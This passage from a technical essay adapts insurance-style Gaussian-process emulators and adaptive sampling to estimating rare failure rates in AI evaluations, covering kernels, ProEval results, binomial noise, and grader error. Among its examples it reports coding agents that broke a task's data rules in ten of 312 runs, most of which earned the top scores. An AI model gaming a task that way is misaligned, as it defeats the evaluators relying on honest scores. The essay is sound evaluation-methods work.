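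The bias was much larger early on, particularly when the emulator had poor noise estimates. After the first round, ST-GP underestimated the loss by about 915, or 23%, with stochastic kriging and by 166 with the varying-noise model. These errors fell to 206 and 114 by round 10, and to 49 and 28 by round 100.

ST-GP can fairly be called "essentially unbiased" at the end of this test, but the problem was smooth and the pilot had already roughly located the tail. Neither case study includes an isolated group of bad scenarios that the pilot could miss.

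### Evidence from larger problems

Each case study uses one fixed list of scenarios, so the 100 trials show how the results vary with simulation noise, but not how they would vary with another portfolio or list. Independent tests would help, but there has been little direct follow-up. Ludkovski's 2026 review, *Gaussian process models in actuarial science*, covers pricing, mortality and claims reserves and does not cite the 2018 study. It does list emulators with varying noise for variable annuities (savings contracts with investment guarantees) as needing more investigation.

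*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the savings from smoothing. It reports that if f is smooth enough, the best number of runs per scenario can stay constant, at around one, instead of growing as the cube root of the budget. Failure rates across a set of agent tasks may not be smooth enough for this result to apply.

Tests on larger insurance problems mostly use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. In *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance*, nested simulation had average errors of 2% to 19% across five reported results, compared with 2% to 7% for the best neural network. Nested simulation had low bias and very high variance in that study, whereas its main problem in the option portfolio was bias. Smoothing can therefore help by reducing variance in one problem and bias in another.

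In *A machine learning approach to portfolio pricing and risk management* (2020), the neural network gave the best results in most tests on a variable annuity, but the worst when it had only 1,000 training samples and the contract lasted 40 periods, which makes the problem high-dimensional. The paper also notes that the fitting process minimized the error over all cash flows, while the accuracy test covered only the tail. Adaptive sampling addresses that mismatch directly, but Risk and Ludkovski tested it with no more than six inputs.

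*Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) estimates the probability that a loss exceeds a known threshold without using an emulator, and treats the bias of nested simulation as a critical factor in the estimate's accuracy. The number of inputs matters less to methods like this because they don't need similar scenarios to have similar scores. An emulator relies on that similarity, so an evaluator must first find a way to measure how similar two prompts or tasks are.

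## Turning prompts and tasks into inputs for the emulator

An evaluator can rule out a scenario without running it only if results from other scenarios help predict its score. In the earlier two-task example, where tasks A and B had a correlation of 0.8, unlimited runs of A cut the standard deviation for B from 5 percentage points to 3. In general, it falls to 5√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 4.3 points, and with 0.2 only to 4.9. Adding more weakly related tasks doesn't help much, because even with unlimited runs of any number of tasks, all correlated at 0.2 with B and with one another, the standard deviation for B would stay above 4.4 points.

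An AI evaluator can measure how similar two tasks are by comparing the parameters that describe them, embeddings of their text, or earlier models' results on them.

### Task parameters

The closest equivalent to an insurer's risk factors is a set of numeric parameters that the evaluator chooses when building the tasks. In a scenario like Gray Swan's shared build cache, an evaluator could vary how much space the agent has to free, how many files other teams are using, and whether a warning marks those files. Each task then has exact coordinates, and each parameter can have its own length-scale. A collection of real user prompts has no such parameters.

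A language model can also assign the numbers afterwards. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used one to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as the amount of logical reasoning required. They added a measure of how hard each answer was to guess, then trained a simple classifier to predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. The table gives the average probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance).

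| Inputs to the classifier | Familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each question's demands | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |

The ratings held up best on new tasks, although their score fell to about 0.75 when Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks. The embeddings were an old kind that averages a fixed vector for each word, so a modern embedding model would probably have done better. The models also failed often, on 16% to 90% of questions. Ratings that predict whether a question is too hard may not predict whether an agent will cheat.

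### Text embeddings

An embedding model converts any prompt or other text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings usually get similar embeddings. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) embeds short descriptions of capabilities, such as "integration by parts", and uses a Gaussian process on the embeddings to choose which capability to test next.

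The insurance kernel works poorly with so many inputs because it multiplies the correlations from each one. Two economies that differ by a tenth of a length-scale in each of six inputs have a correlation of 0.95, but the same difference in each of 1,024 inputs gives two prompts a correlation of 0.0002. Longer length-scales would solve this, but an analyst can't estimate 1,024 of them from a pilot of 100 scenarios. It is more practical to compress the embeddings first, or to use a kernel that depends on one overall distance.

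Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether embeddings can predict rare failures. They took the prompts that had not failed in five runs and tried to predict which would fail at least once in 150 separate runs. Their predictor, a set of decision trees, used 1,024-number embeddings and 35 simple text features, and learned only from the five-run results. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the top tenth by predicted risk failed, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed all five runs. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

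So the embeddings and text features contained useful information, but not enough to discard most of the prompts. The top tenth of prompts contained only 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. In Risk and Ludkovski's option portfolio, by contrast, the first screening removed about 95% of scenarios and the final estimate was still accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to embeddings, because a prompt counted as a hidden failure even if it failed only once in 150 runs. A prompt that fails half the time would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in the first five runs, so few of the hidden failures can have been prompts that fail that often.

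The best features also depended on the model. The simple text features alone found hidden failures at 2.48 times the chance rate for Qwen, but at only 1.12 times for Gemma. Ranking prompts from longest to shortest did almost as well as embeddings for Gemma (1.64 versus 1.73 times the chance rate), but worse than chance for Qwen (0.82 times).

### Earlier models' results

Two questions can be related even if their wording has nothing in common. If the models that failed one also failed the other, a new model's result on the first is evidence about the second. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2026, build a Gaussian process prior from such patterns. With yᵢ(z) as the score of earlier model i on item z, and N earlier models, the prior mean and kernel are

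μ(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(z)

C(z, z′) = [1/(N − 1)] Σᵢ (yᵢ(z) − μ(z)) (yᵢ(z′) − μ(z′))

In this invented example with four earlier models, 1 means failure. The last column gives the predictions after a new model fails question 1, assuming a noise variance of 1/6.

| Question | Earlier models' results | Prior mean | Covariance with question 1 | Updated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
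| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Question 4 is a serious problem for anyone looking for rare failures. Because every earlier model passed it, its prior variance is zero, and the emulator would keep predicting zero even if the evaluator ran question 4 and the new model failed. Earlier models would often all pass an item that each of them could fail. If 15 earlier models each answered an item once, and each had a 5% chance of failing, all of them would pass 46% of the time. If the chance of failing were 1%, that would rise to 86%.

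An analyst could give each item its own extra variance, so that a failure at least raises the estimate for that item. If the analyst also added an embedding kernel to the score-based one, the failure would raise the estimates for similar prompts too.

The score-based kernel also requires every earlier model to have answered the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) instead compares models through embeddings of their responses, so the models can have answered different prompts.

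### ProEval's procedure and results

ProEval estimates a model's average failure rate on a benchmark as follows:

1. Select earlier models whose errors on other benchmarks resemble those of the target model.
2. Build the prior mean and kernel from their results.
3. Find the item whose result would most reduce the variance of the estimated average.
4. Run the target model on that item, update the emulator, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.
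5. Average the predictions for all items, including those never run.

Huang and colleagues also tested versions that replace the score-based kernel with one based on embeddings. They treated the pass/fail grades as normally distributed to keep the calculations manageable. In a separate test, a version designed for pass/fail grades often did worse.

They tested 16 models on nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 items each. Five datasets covered mathematics, reasoning, images and law. In the four safety datasets, the models judged whether content was harmful, and a failure meant disagreeing with human raters. These datasets therefore don't measure how often the models themselves behave harmfully.

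ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true average failure rate. With the score-based kernel, one or two samples were often enough. One or two pass/fail results can't determine a rate that precisely, so most of the accuracy must have come from the earlier models' results.

The table shows the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, when ProEval could run only 1% of each dataset.

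| Dataset | Random sampling | Score-based kernel | Raw embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 |

The score-based kernel beat random sampling on all nine datasets, even when ProEval picked the items at random. Raw embeddings with active selection lost to random sampling on seven. With these embeddings, active selection gave worse estimates than random selection on five datasets, so using a poor kernel to choose items can be worse than choosing them at random. Training an extra layer on top of the embeddings helped somewhat, but still lost to random sampling on five datasets.

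Raw embeddings performed worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for GPT-4o they beat random sampling on eight of nine datasets. The paper reports results for 140 model-dataset pairs across all 16 models. Raw embeddings beat random sampling in 94 of these pairs, and the score-based kernel did so in 116.

Luck affects the individual results, because each ProEval figure comes from a single deterministic run, while those for random sampling average five. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an embedding version with a fixed prior mean of 0.5 and no earlier results beat random sampling on six datasets, although it had less information than the version in the table. (The paper is inconsistent about that version. It describes a prior mean taken from other models' scores, but reports identical errors in a separate experiment with a neutral prior.)

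The choice of embedding model may matter too. In a small test on StrategyQA with 50 samples, the error ranged from 4.3 points with the best of four embedding models to 9.0 with the worst.

### Negative transfer

Results from earlier models can also make the emulator less accurate when the new model fails on different inputs. Huang and colleagues call this negative transfer. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the score-based estimate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score-based kernel did worse on four of seven datasets. When they built priors from different pairs of earlier models, a bad pair could produce an error 100 times as large as a good one.

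To prevent this, ProEval groups models by their question-level results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the target's group. If the group contains fewer than three other models, it gives no estimate. In 78 tests, this rule left 17 without an estimate and reduced the mean error from 3.9 points to 2.7. But using every earlier model, with no grouping and no tests left out, gave a mean error of 2.8 points over all 78. The grouping did lower the median error, from 1.3 points to 1.1. A stricter rule, which required at least one earlier model with closely correlated results, cut the mean error to 1.7 points but left 42 of the 78 tests without an estimate.

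Safety evaluators often want to test a model because it is new and more capable than its predecessors, but transfer is weakest for such models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of predicting results on 19 benchmarks from a subset of each benchmark's items. All 11 relied on similarity between models, and few beat a simple random sample when the new model was stronger than those used for training.

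More historical data may not solve the problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts whole benchmark scores, found that a few results from the new model help more than results from additional earlier models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that, with only five earlier models, a well-chosen random subset of items did better than learned predictors. A score-based kernel is probably most useful to a developer who repeatedly tests similar versions of one model on a fixed set of tasks.

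### From an average to a tail estimate

ProEval's main results concern the average failure rate, and predictions can get the average right while being wrong about which items are worst. An accuracy of one percentage point is also useless for rare failures, because if the true rate is 0.1%, guessing zero without running anything is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

The rule for choosing items doesn't concentrate on failures either. It depends on the posterior variance, which the results don't affect when the kernel is fixed. An evaluator could therefore list every item before the first run, which is convenient for parallel testing. But ten failures in one part of the benchmark would not lead to extra runs there, whereas under ST-GP they could.

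To find failures, ProEval uses a different rule, which does depend on earlier results. Among the items that the emulator predicts might fail, it runs those with the most uncertain predictions. With raw embeddings and 100 runs on existing StrategyQA questions, 48% of the chosen items were failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K the figures were 30% and 7%. The StrategyQA result is surprising, because raw embeddings had twice the error of random sampling when estimating this model's average on that dataset. A kernel can evidently rank items usefully even when it estimates the average badly.

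This is better evidence for a tail method than the headline result. But the failures were common and the target model ran at temperature zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether ProEval could find a prompt that fails once in 50 attempts. In the paper, a language model also wrote new questions based on likely failures. This helps find weaknesses, but it changes the set of scenarios whose tail the evaluator wants to estimate.

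### Failures that depend on one detail

Zhou and colleagues note that small variations in a task can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose two versions of an agent task differ only in that a tool returns an error in one of them. The agent never fails the ordinary version but fails the error version half the time. The emulator gives each score a prior mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and it gives the two scores a correlation of 0.95 because the task descriptions are almost the same.

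If the evaluator runs only the ordinary version, enough times to make noise negligible, the emulator predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for the error version, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The true rate is 32 standard deviations higher. If the evaluator runs only the error version, the emulator predicts a 47.6% failure rate for the ordinary version and high rates for other close neighbours.

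The second mistake wastes some runs, but an evaluator estimating the tail average will correct it by running those neighbours and finding that they are safe. The first mistake can last until the end of the evaluation, because nothing would lead an acquisition rule to select the error version.

Adding an input for whether the tool returns an error would let the emulator separate the two versions. But the evaluator has to suspect the cause before adding the input, and a failure that occurs at only one value of a numerical parameter is even harder to handle this way. For causes nobody suspects, the evaluator has to rely on the random reserve described earlier.

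### Testing the inputs before adaptive sampling

Before spending most of the budget adaptively, the evaluator should check whether the emulator can predict high scores in scenarios it was not fitted to. Average accuracy over all scenarios is a poor test. In the earlier set of 10,000 tasks, an emulator that predicted zero for every task would have an average error of only 0.26 percentage points while missing all 100 tasks that ever fail.

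A better test has four steps:

1. Divide the scenarios into about five parts, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Predict the scores in each part with an emulator fitted to the other four.
3. Make fresh runs of the scenarios with the highest predictions, and of a random sample of the rest.
4. Estimate what share of the high-scoring scenarios had high predictions.

Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment is a good model for this. They kept prompts with the same intent in the same part of the data, because otherwise the predictor could succeed by recognizing a reworded prompt. They also used separate runs to check the predictions.

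Suppose the evaluator holds out 2,000 scenarios. Fresh runs of the 200 with the highest predictions show that 30 fail more than 10% of the time. A random sample of 300 from the other 1,800 contains five such scenarios, which suggests about 30 among the 1,800. Screening out everything below the top tenth would therefore lose about half of the scenarios that fail this often.

The evaluator should also check whether the emulator's uncertainties are realistic by comparing its errors with their predicted size, √(s²(z) + τ²(z)/r), where r is the number of fresh runs. This check should use the scenarios with the highest predictions, not the highest observed scores. Shrinkage makes even a correct emulator underestimate the worst scenarios, so selecting by observed score would make it look biased.

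Running each of those 500 scenarios 20 times would take 10,000 runs, as many as Risk and Ludkovski used for a complete estimate. With full results from an earlier version of the system, the test would need far fewer new runs. For a score-based kernel, the evaluator should hold out whole models and predict each one only from models released before it, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* does. Holding out models at random can make the kernel look better than it is. In one test by *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), every selection method gave less accurate predictions for new models than for randomly held-out models.

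The worst scenarios are usually too rare to test the emulator on directly. Among 2,000 held-out scenarios, only ten belong to the worst 0.5%, so the evaluator has to use a broader group, such as the worst 5%. There is little reason to trust an emulator with the worst 0.5% if it can't identify the worst 5%, and even one that can may miss a small group of severe failures with a different cause.

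## Noise from sampling the model's outputs

The kernel determines how far a result influences the estimates for similar scenarios, and the noise variance determines how much weight the result gets. Risk and Ludkovski's emulator assumes independent normal noise, with a variance that the analyst estimates separately from the score. Pass/fail results fit this assumption poorly, especially when failures are rare.

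### Binomial noise

If the runs of a scenario are independent and each fails with probability p, the share of r runs that fail has variance

p(1 − p) / r

For p below one half, this variance grows with p, so the noise is largest in the tail, where the evaluator most needs accurate scores. Relative to the failure rate, however, the noise is largest when failures are rarest.

| True failure rate | Runs for a standard error of one percentage point | Runs for a standard error of a tenth of the rate |
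|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 |

Separating two similar tasks takes many runs too. To tell a task that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 12% of the time, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the evaluator needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

runs of each. The two tasks together would use about three-quarters of the 10,000 runs that Risk and Ludkovski spent on a whole estimate. Fortunately, a tail estimate doesn't need a perfect ranking. If one of these tasks is the 50th worst and the evaluator picks the other, the mistake adds only two points of error to the VaR.

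The noise is still worse than in the insurance tests. For the option portfolio, the standard deviation of a single run near the quantile was about as large as the VaR. For a task that fails 10% of the time, the standard deviation of a single run is three times the failure rate, so the same relative accuracy takes nine times as many runs as it did for the portfolio. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes 99 times as many as for the portfolio.

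### When every run passes

Stochastic kriging treats the score of a task with no observed failures as exactly 0%. Of tasks that fail 5% of the time, 36% will show no failures even after 20 runs. The acquisition rules won't select such a task again, because its estimated uncertainty is already zero. The false certainty also affects estimates for similar tasks. With the prior from the two-scenario example, 20 passes for task A would lower the estimate for task B from 2% to 0.4%.

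Ordinary error bars collapse in the same way. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual normal-based 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even though the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, which stays wide when no failures are observed. For 20 passes out of 20, it extends up to a failure rate of 16%.

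Taking the noise variance from the prior avoids a noise variance of zero. The table shows task A from the two-scenario example and adds the case of no failures. Its last row uses that example's beta prior.

| Source of the noise variance | Estimate after 4 failures in 20 | Standard deviation | Estimate after 0 failures in 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 6.3% | 4.4 points | 0% | 0 |
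| Prior rate | 14.9% | 2.7 points | 0.6% | 2.7 points |
| Average of p(1 − p) over the prior | 15.4% | 2.5 points | 0.5% | 2.5 points |
| None needed (beta calculation) | 15.4% | 6.8 points | 0.5% | 1.3 points |

The third row uses a noise variance of [μ(1 − μ) − σ²]/r, where μ and σ are the prior mean and standard deviation. This reproduces the beta estimates exactly, but not their uncertainty. A normal model with fixed noise gives the same standard deviation to a task with four failures as to a task with none, although the first standard deviation should be about five times as large. An acquisition rule would then allocate too few runs to tasks where the model has already failed.

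### Smoothed variances and pseudo-counts

The varying-noise model of Binois and colleagues smooths the noise variance across similar tasks, so a task with no failures gets a positive variance if there were failures on similar tasks. If there were none, the smoothed variance can still be close to zero. Estimating the variance separately also uses scarce data, even though the failure rate already determines it.

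An analyst might instead calculate the variance from the emulator's own prediction, refit, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. In the example with four failures, this gives 8.9%, still well below the 15.4% from the beta calculation.

Pseudo-counts are simpler. Bowyer and colleagues' default prior amounts to adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so 20 passes give an estimated failure rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. This works well for the noise variance, giving 0.0022 against a correct value of 0.0024 for a task that fails 5% of the time, but badly for the score. If 10,000 tasks never fail and each gets 20 runs, the estimated tail quantile would be 4.5%. The evaluator should either use pseudo-counts only for the variance or fit them to the pilot results. The beta prior in the table adds only 0.14 failures and 6.7 passes.

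### Logits and binomial likelihoods

The logit of a failure rate is log(p/(1 − p)). It can take any value, so an emulator fitted to logits never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. But the logit of an observed rate of zero is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add half a failure and half a pass:

log[(k + ½) / (r − k + ½)]

where k is the number of failures. The approximate noise variance is then 1/(k + ½) + 1/(r − k + ½), which is 2.05 for no failures in 20 runs and 0.28 for four. The emulator therefore gives the zero less weight, as it should. The cost is a new bias. Twenty straight passes become a rate of 2.4% and 200 become 0.25%, so two tasks that never fail can appear to differ tenfold because one had more runs.

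A binomial likelihood avoids the adjustment. The analyst puts the Gaussian process prior on an unobserved function g(z), converts g(z) to a failure probability, and models the counts directly:

k ~ Binomial(r, p(z)), where log[p(z)/(1 − p(z))] = g(z)

Zero failures in 200 runs then count as stronger evidence than zero in 20. Repeated runs still save computation, because the calculation uses only k and r for each scenario. However, the posterior no longer has an exact formula, so the analyst has to approximate it after every batch. One option is Laplace's method, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable values of g.

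Planning the next batch is also harder, because the reduction in variance now depends on how many runs fail. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) solves part of this problem by giving a formula for the probability that a given scenario is beyond a threshold after one more pass or fail at another scenario, which is what a rule like SE-GP needs. A batch of 20 runs has 21 possible failure counts, so the calculation grows with the batch size.

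The evidence on whether this effort pays off is mixed. Huang and colleagues' pass/fail version of ProEval, a Gaussian process classifier fitted with Laplace's method, often did worse than the normal one. With 1% of each dataset, its error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16.5 percentage points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, compared with 1.1 and 0.5 for the normal model with the score-based kernel. Their explanation is that a pass/fail likelihood requires approximations, because it has no closed formula for the posterior of the average or for the objective used to train the prior, and that these approximations can cancel out the benefit of a better noise model. They add that firm conclusions need more research.

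That comparison provides little evidence about tails, because the target was an average and 1% of a dataset is at most about 20 graded answers, each a single 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues also tried rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 before averaging. With the score-based kernel, rounding reduced the error on four datasets and increased it on five, including from 0.6 to 8.3 points on MMLU. Rounding would be useless for rare failures because it turns a predicted 10% failure rate into zero.

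In *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018), a classifier also beat the model with normal noise only in some cases. But the classifier there used only the sign of the simulations' continuous outputs, so it lost information about magnitude that pass/fail grades don't contain. The best model in most of those tests assumed heavy-tailed Student-t noise, which suits insurance losses better than pass/fail grades.

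### Tail averages on a logit scale

A tail average is a mean of failure rates, so the evaluator has to convert logits back into rates before averaging. For example, if a model fails one task 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, its average failure rate is 30%, but averaging the logits first and then converting gives 25%.

Uncertainty about the failure rates has a larger effect. Suppose the logit of a task's failure rate has a normal posterior with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.5. Converting the mean to a rate gives 4.7%, which is the median failure rate, but the expected failure rate is 9.7%. An evaluator who converts only the means will therefore understate the tail average. The quantile is less sensitive because converting logits to rates doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

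Using the whole posterior avoids this, but the earlier warning about overly wide uncertainties still applies. If 10,000 tasks the evaluator hasn't run each have a median predicted rate of 0.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, about 290 of them would exceed 10% in an average draw, nearly six times the number of tasks in the tail.

An acquisition rule that works with logits also misdirects evaluations when the goal is to estimate a tail average. The gap between 0.1% and 0.3% is as wide on the logit scale as the gap between 10% and 25%, although the second gap affects the average much more. The rule should use the uncertainty in the failure rate after converting from logits.

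### Severity scores instead of pass/fail grades

Many pass/fail grades are derived from more detailed scores, and keeping the full score can reduce the noise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used a judge that scores harmfulness at five levels from 0 to 1, and counted an output as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. A score between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), and only a pass/fail score reaches that limit. If a task scores 0.25 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.015. A pass/fail grade with the same mean has a variance of 0.09, so it needs six times as many runs to estimate the mean equally precisely.

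But a task that causes the worst possible outcome one time in ten can have the same mean severity as a task that causes a trivial problem every time. The evaluator could distinguish them by using one emulator for the probability of failure and another for the severity of failures. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes a similar split between whether a run succeeds and how well it scores if it does, because rare, severe failures inflate the variance far out of proportion to their frequency. However, the severity emulator would learn only from failed runs, and fifty runs of a task that fails 10% of the time provide about five.

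A score also has to measure the failure itself, not just the quality of the work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a model that predicts flight delays, and repeated each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and seven of those had the highest scores of all, so an evaluator looking for rule-breaking would have found most of it among the best results.

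Continuous scores can be very noisy too. Among compliant runs, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages.

### Runs that are not independent

All these noise models still assume independent runs. If every pair of runs of a scenario has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(τ²/r) × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

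With 50 runs and ρ = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 5.9, so the 50 runs contain as much information as 8.5 independent ones. No number of runs could provide more information than ten independent ones. The sample variance does not reveal the problem, because an error that all the runs share cancels out of the differences between them.

Here ρ is the correlation that remains once the scenario's own failure probability is known. It differs from the intraclass correlation that *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses to describe how consistent an agent is. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, so it can be high even when repeated runs are fully independent.

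Reusing a random seed can make all the runs identical, in which case ρ is 1 and 50 runs are worth one. A service that stores answers and returns them again has the same effect. (A prompt cache, which stores only the processed input, does not.)

A shared test environment can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored six percentage points higher on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with uncapped computing resources than with strict limits, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, although it did not measure the effect. It suggests running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days.

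Spreading the runs across sessions helps if runs are correlated only within a session. Fifty runs in five sessions of ten would have a variance factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 instead of 5.9. The evaluator can also estimate ρ from the session averages. For a task that fails 10% of the time, averages of ten independent runs have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 13 points if ρ is 0.1. Five sessions of one task are too few to detect that difference, so the evaluator has to pool results from many tasks.

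*Active Learning for Calibrating Entangling Gates via Surrogate-Based Optimization* (2026), a physics paper, points out that a Gaussian process can filter out binomial noise because that noise is uncorrelated from point to point. But some errors affect many scenarios at once. If a slow server raises the failure rate of every task run one afternoon, similar tasks will have similar errors, and the emulator will fit them as if they were a real pattern. The analyst can allow for this by adding a shared error term for each session to the noise matrix Δ, which is then no longer diagonal.

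A change of model version is particularly harmful to adaptive sampling. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiments, but note that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. If a provider updates the model halfway through an evaluation, the estimates for mild scenarios, which got most of their runs in the pilot, will mostly describe the old version, while the tail estimates will mostly describe the new one. Uniform sampling in random order would at least mix the two versions evenly across scenarios. An adaptive evaluator should repeat a few fixed scenarios in every batch to detect version changes.

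### Temperature zero

In practice, some noise remains even at a temperature of zero, when the model always chooses its most probable next token. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason is that servers process requests in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. A forum summary of the same title reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 distinct completions, but only one when the software was designed to be unaffected by batch size.

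Noise at temperature zero can be as large as at normal temperatures. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 rollouts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, running each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the benchmark score was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, no lower than with ordinary sampling.

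Setting the temperature to zero changes the system under test, as does taking a majority vote over several outputs. One coding model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. Another, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference.

Testing at temperature zero can hide rare failures entirely. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one temperature-zero answer per request, the share of requests that produced a harmful output ranged from 0.3% to 16.6%, depending on the model. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, the range was 17.9% to 99.5%. Many of those requests may produce a harmful output only once in thousands of attempts, but a widely used model will get that many. The evaluator should therefore test at the temperature users will get.

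### Long agent rollouts

Small differences early in a rollout can lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair of temperature-zero runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent had to add a method to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched for a particular class while the other checked the source code more broadly. The first produced a broken patch and the second solved the task.

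Many agent tasks have failure rates well away from 0% and 100%, and binomial noise is greatest in this middle range. When DeepSWE-preview ran in a more elaborate agent program, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results. Other failures repeat reliably. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores varied widely across three runs of one task, while the model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs of another. Three runs are enough to suggest whether a task's results vary or repeat, but not to estimate its failure rate.

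### Where the insurance noise model still works

The normal approximation is most accurate in the scenarios that adaptive sampling favours. A task with a 10% failure rate will produce about 100 failures in 1,000 runs, and its observed failure rate will be close to normally distributed. The evaluator can then use the insurance formulas unchanged and estimate the noise variance from the observed rate.

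The errors occur earlier, in the pilot and the first rounds of screening, when most tasks have few runs and no failures. Sample variances are unusable at that stage. A binomial likelihood is the most accurate replacement if the evaluator can refit it after each batch. Another option, which takes less computation, is to average the noise variance over the prior, as in the third row of the earlier table, and use each task's counts to calculate its uncertainty separately.

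Neither replacement makes a few passes informative on their own. If the tail starts at a failure rate of 10%, a task needs 35 straight passes before its whole Wilson interval is below that level. Doing this for 10,000 tasks would take 350,000 runs, so even with the right noise model, screening has to rely mostly on results from similar tasks.

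## Errors from automated grading

Extra runs can't correct a grader that keeps making the same mistake. They only reduce the emulator's uncertainty around the wrong value.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Language-model graders often give different verdicts when they grade the same case again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several graders three times on the same cases from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. The most consistent one, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

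A grader that disagrees with itself on the same answer does limited harm. Each new run also gets a new grade, so the disagreement is already part of the binomial run noise and averages out with it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but that is about the same as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

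Averaging removes the random scatter in grades but not the grader's average error. With pass/fail grades, that error is rarely zero, because a mistake on a safe output can only raise the measured failure rate. Even if the mistakes are random, wrongly flagging 1% of safe outputs adds one percentage point to the measured rate for every safe scenario.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 graders scored 2,377 student essays several times each. One or two scores per essay were enough to make a grader's results repeatable. But graders that agreed about equally well with human rankings differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Repeating the grading did not bring their scores closer to the human scores. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), agreement across repeated grades measures only the randomness of the grader's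 sampling. To learn how often a grader wrongly passes or fails an output, an evaluator needs trusted labels, usually from people.

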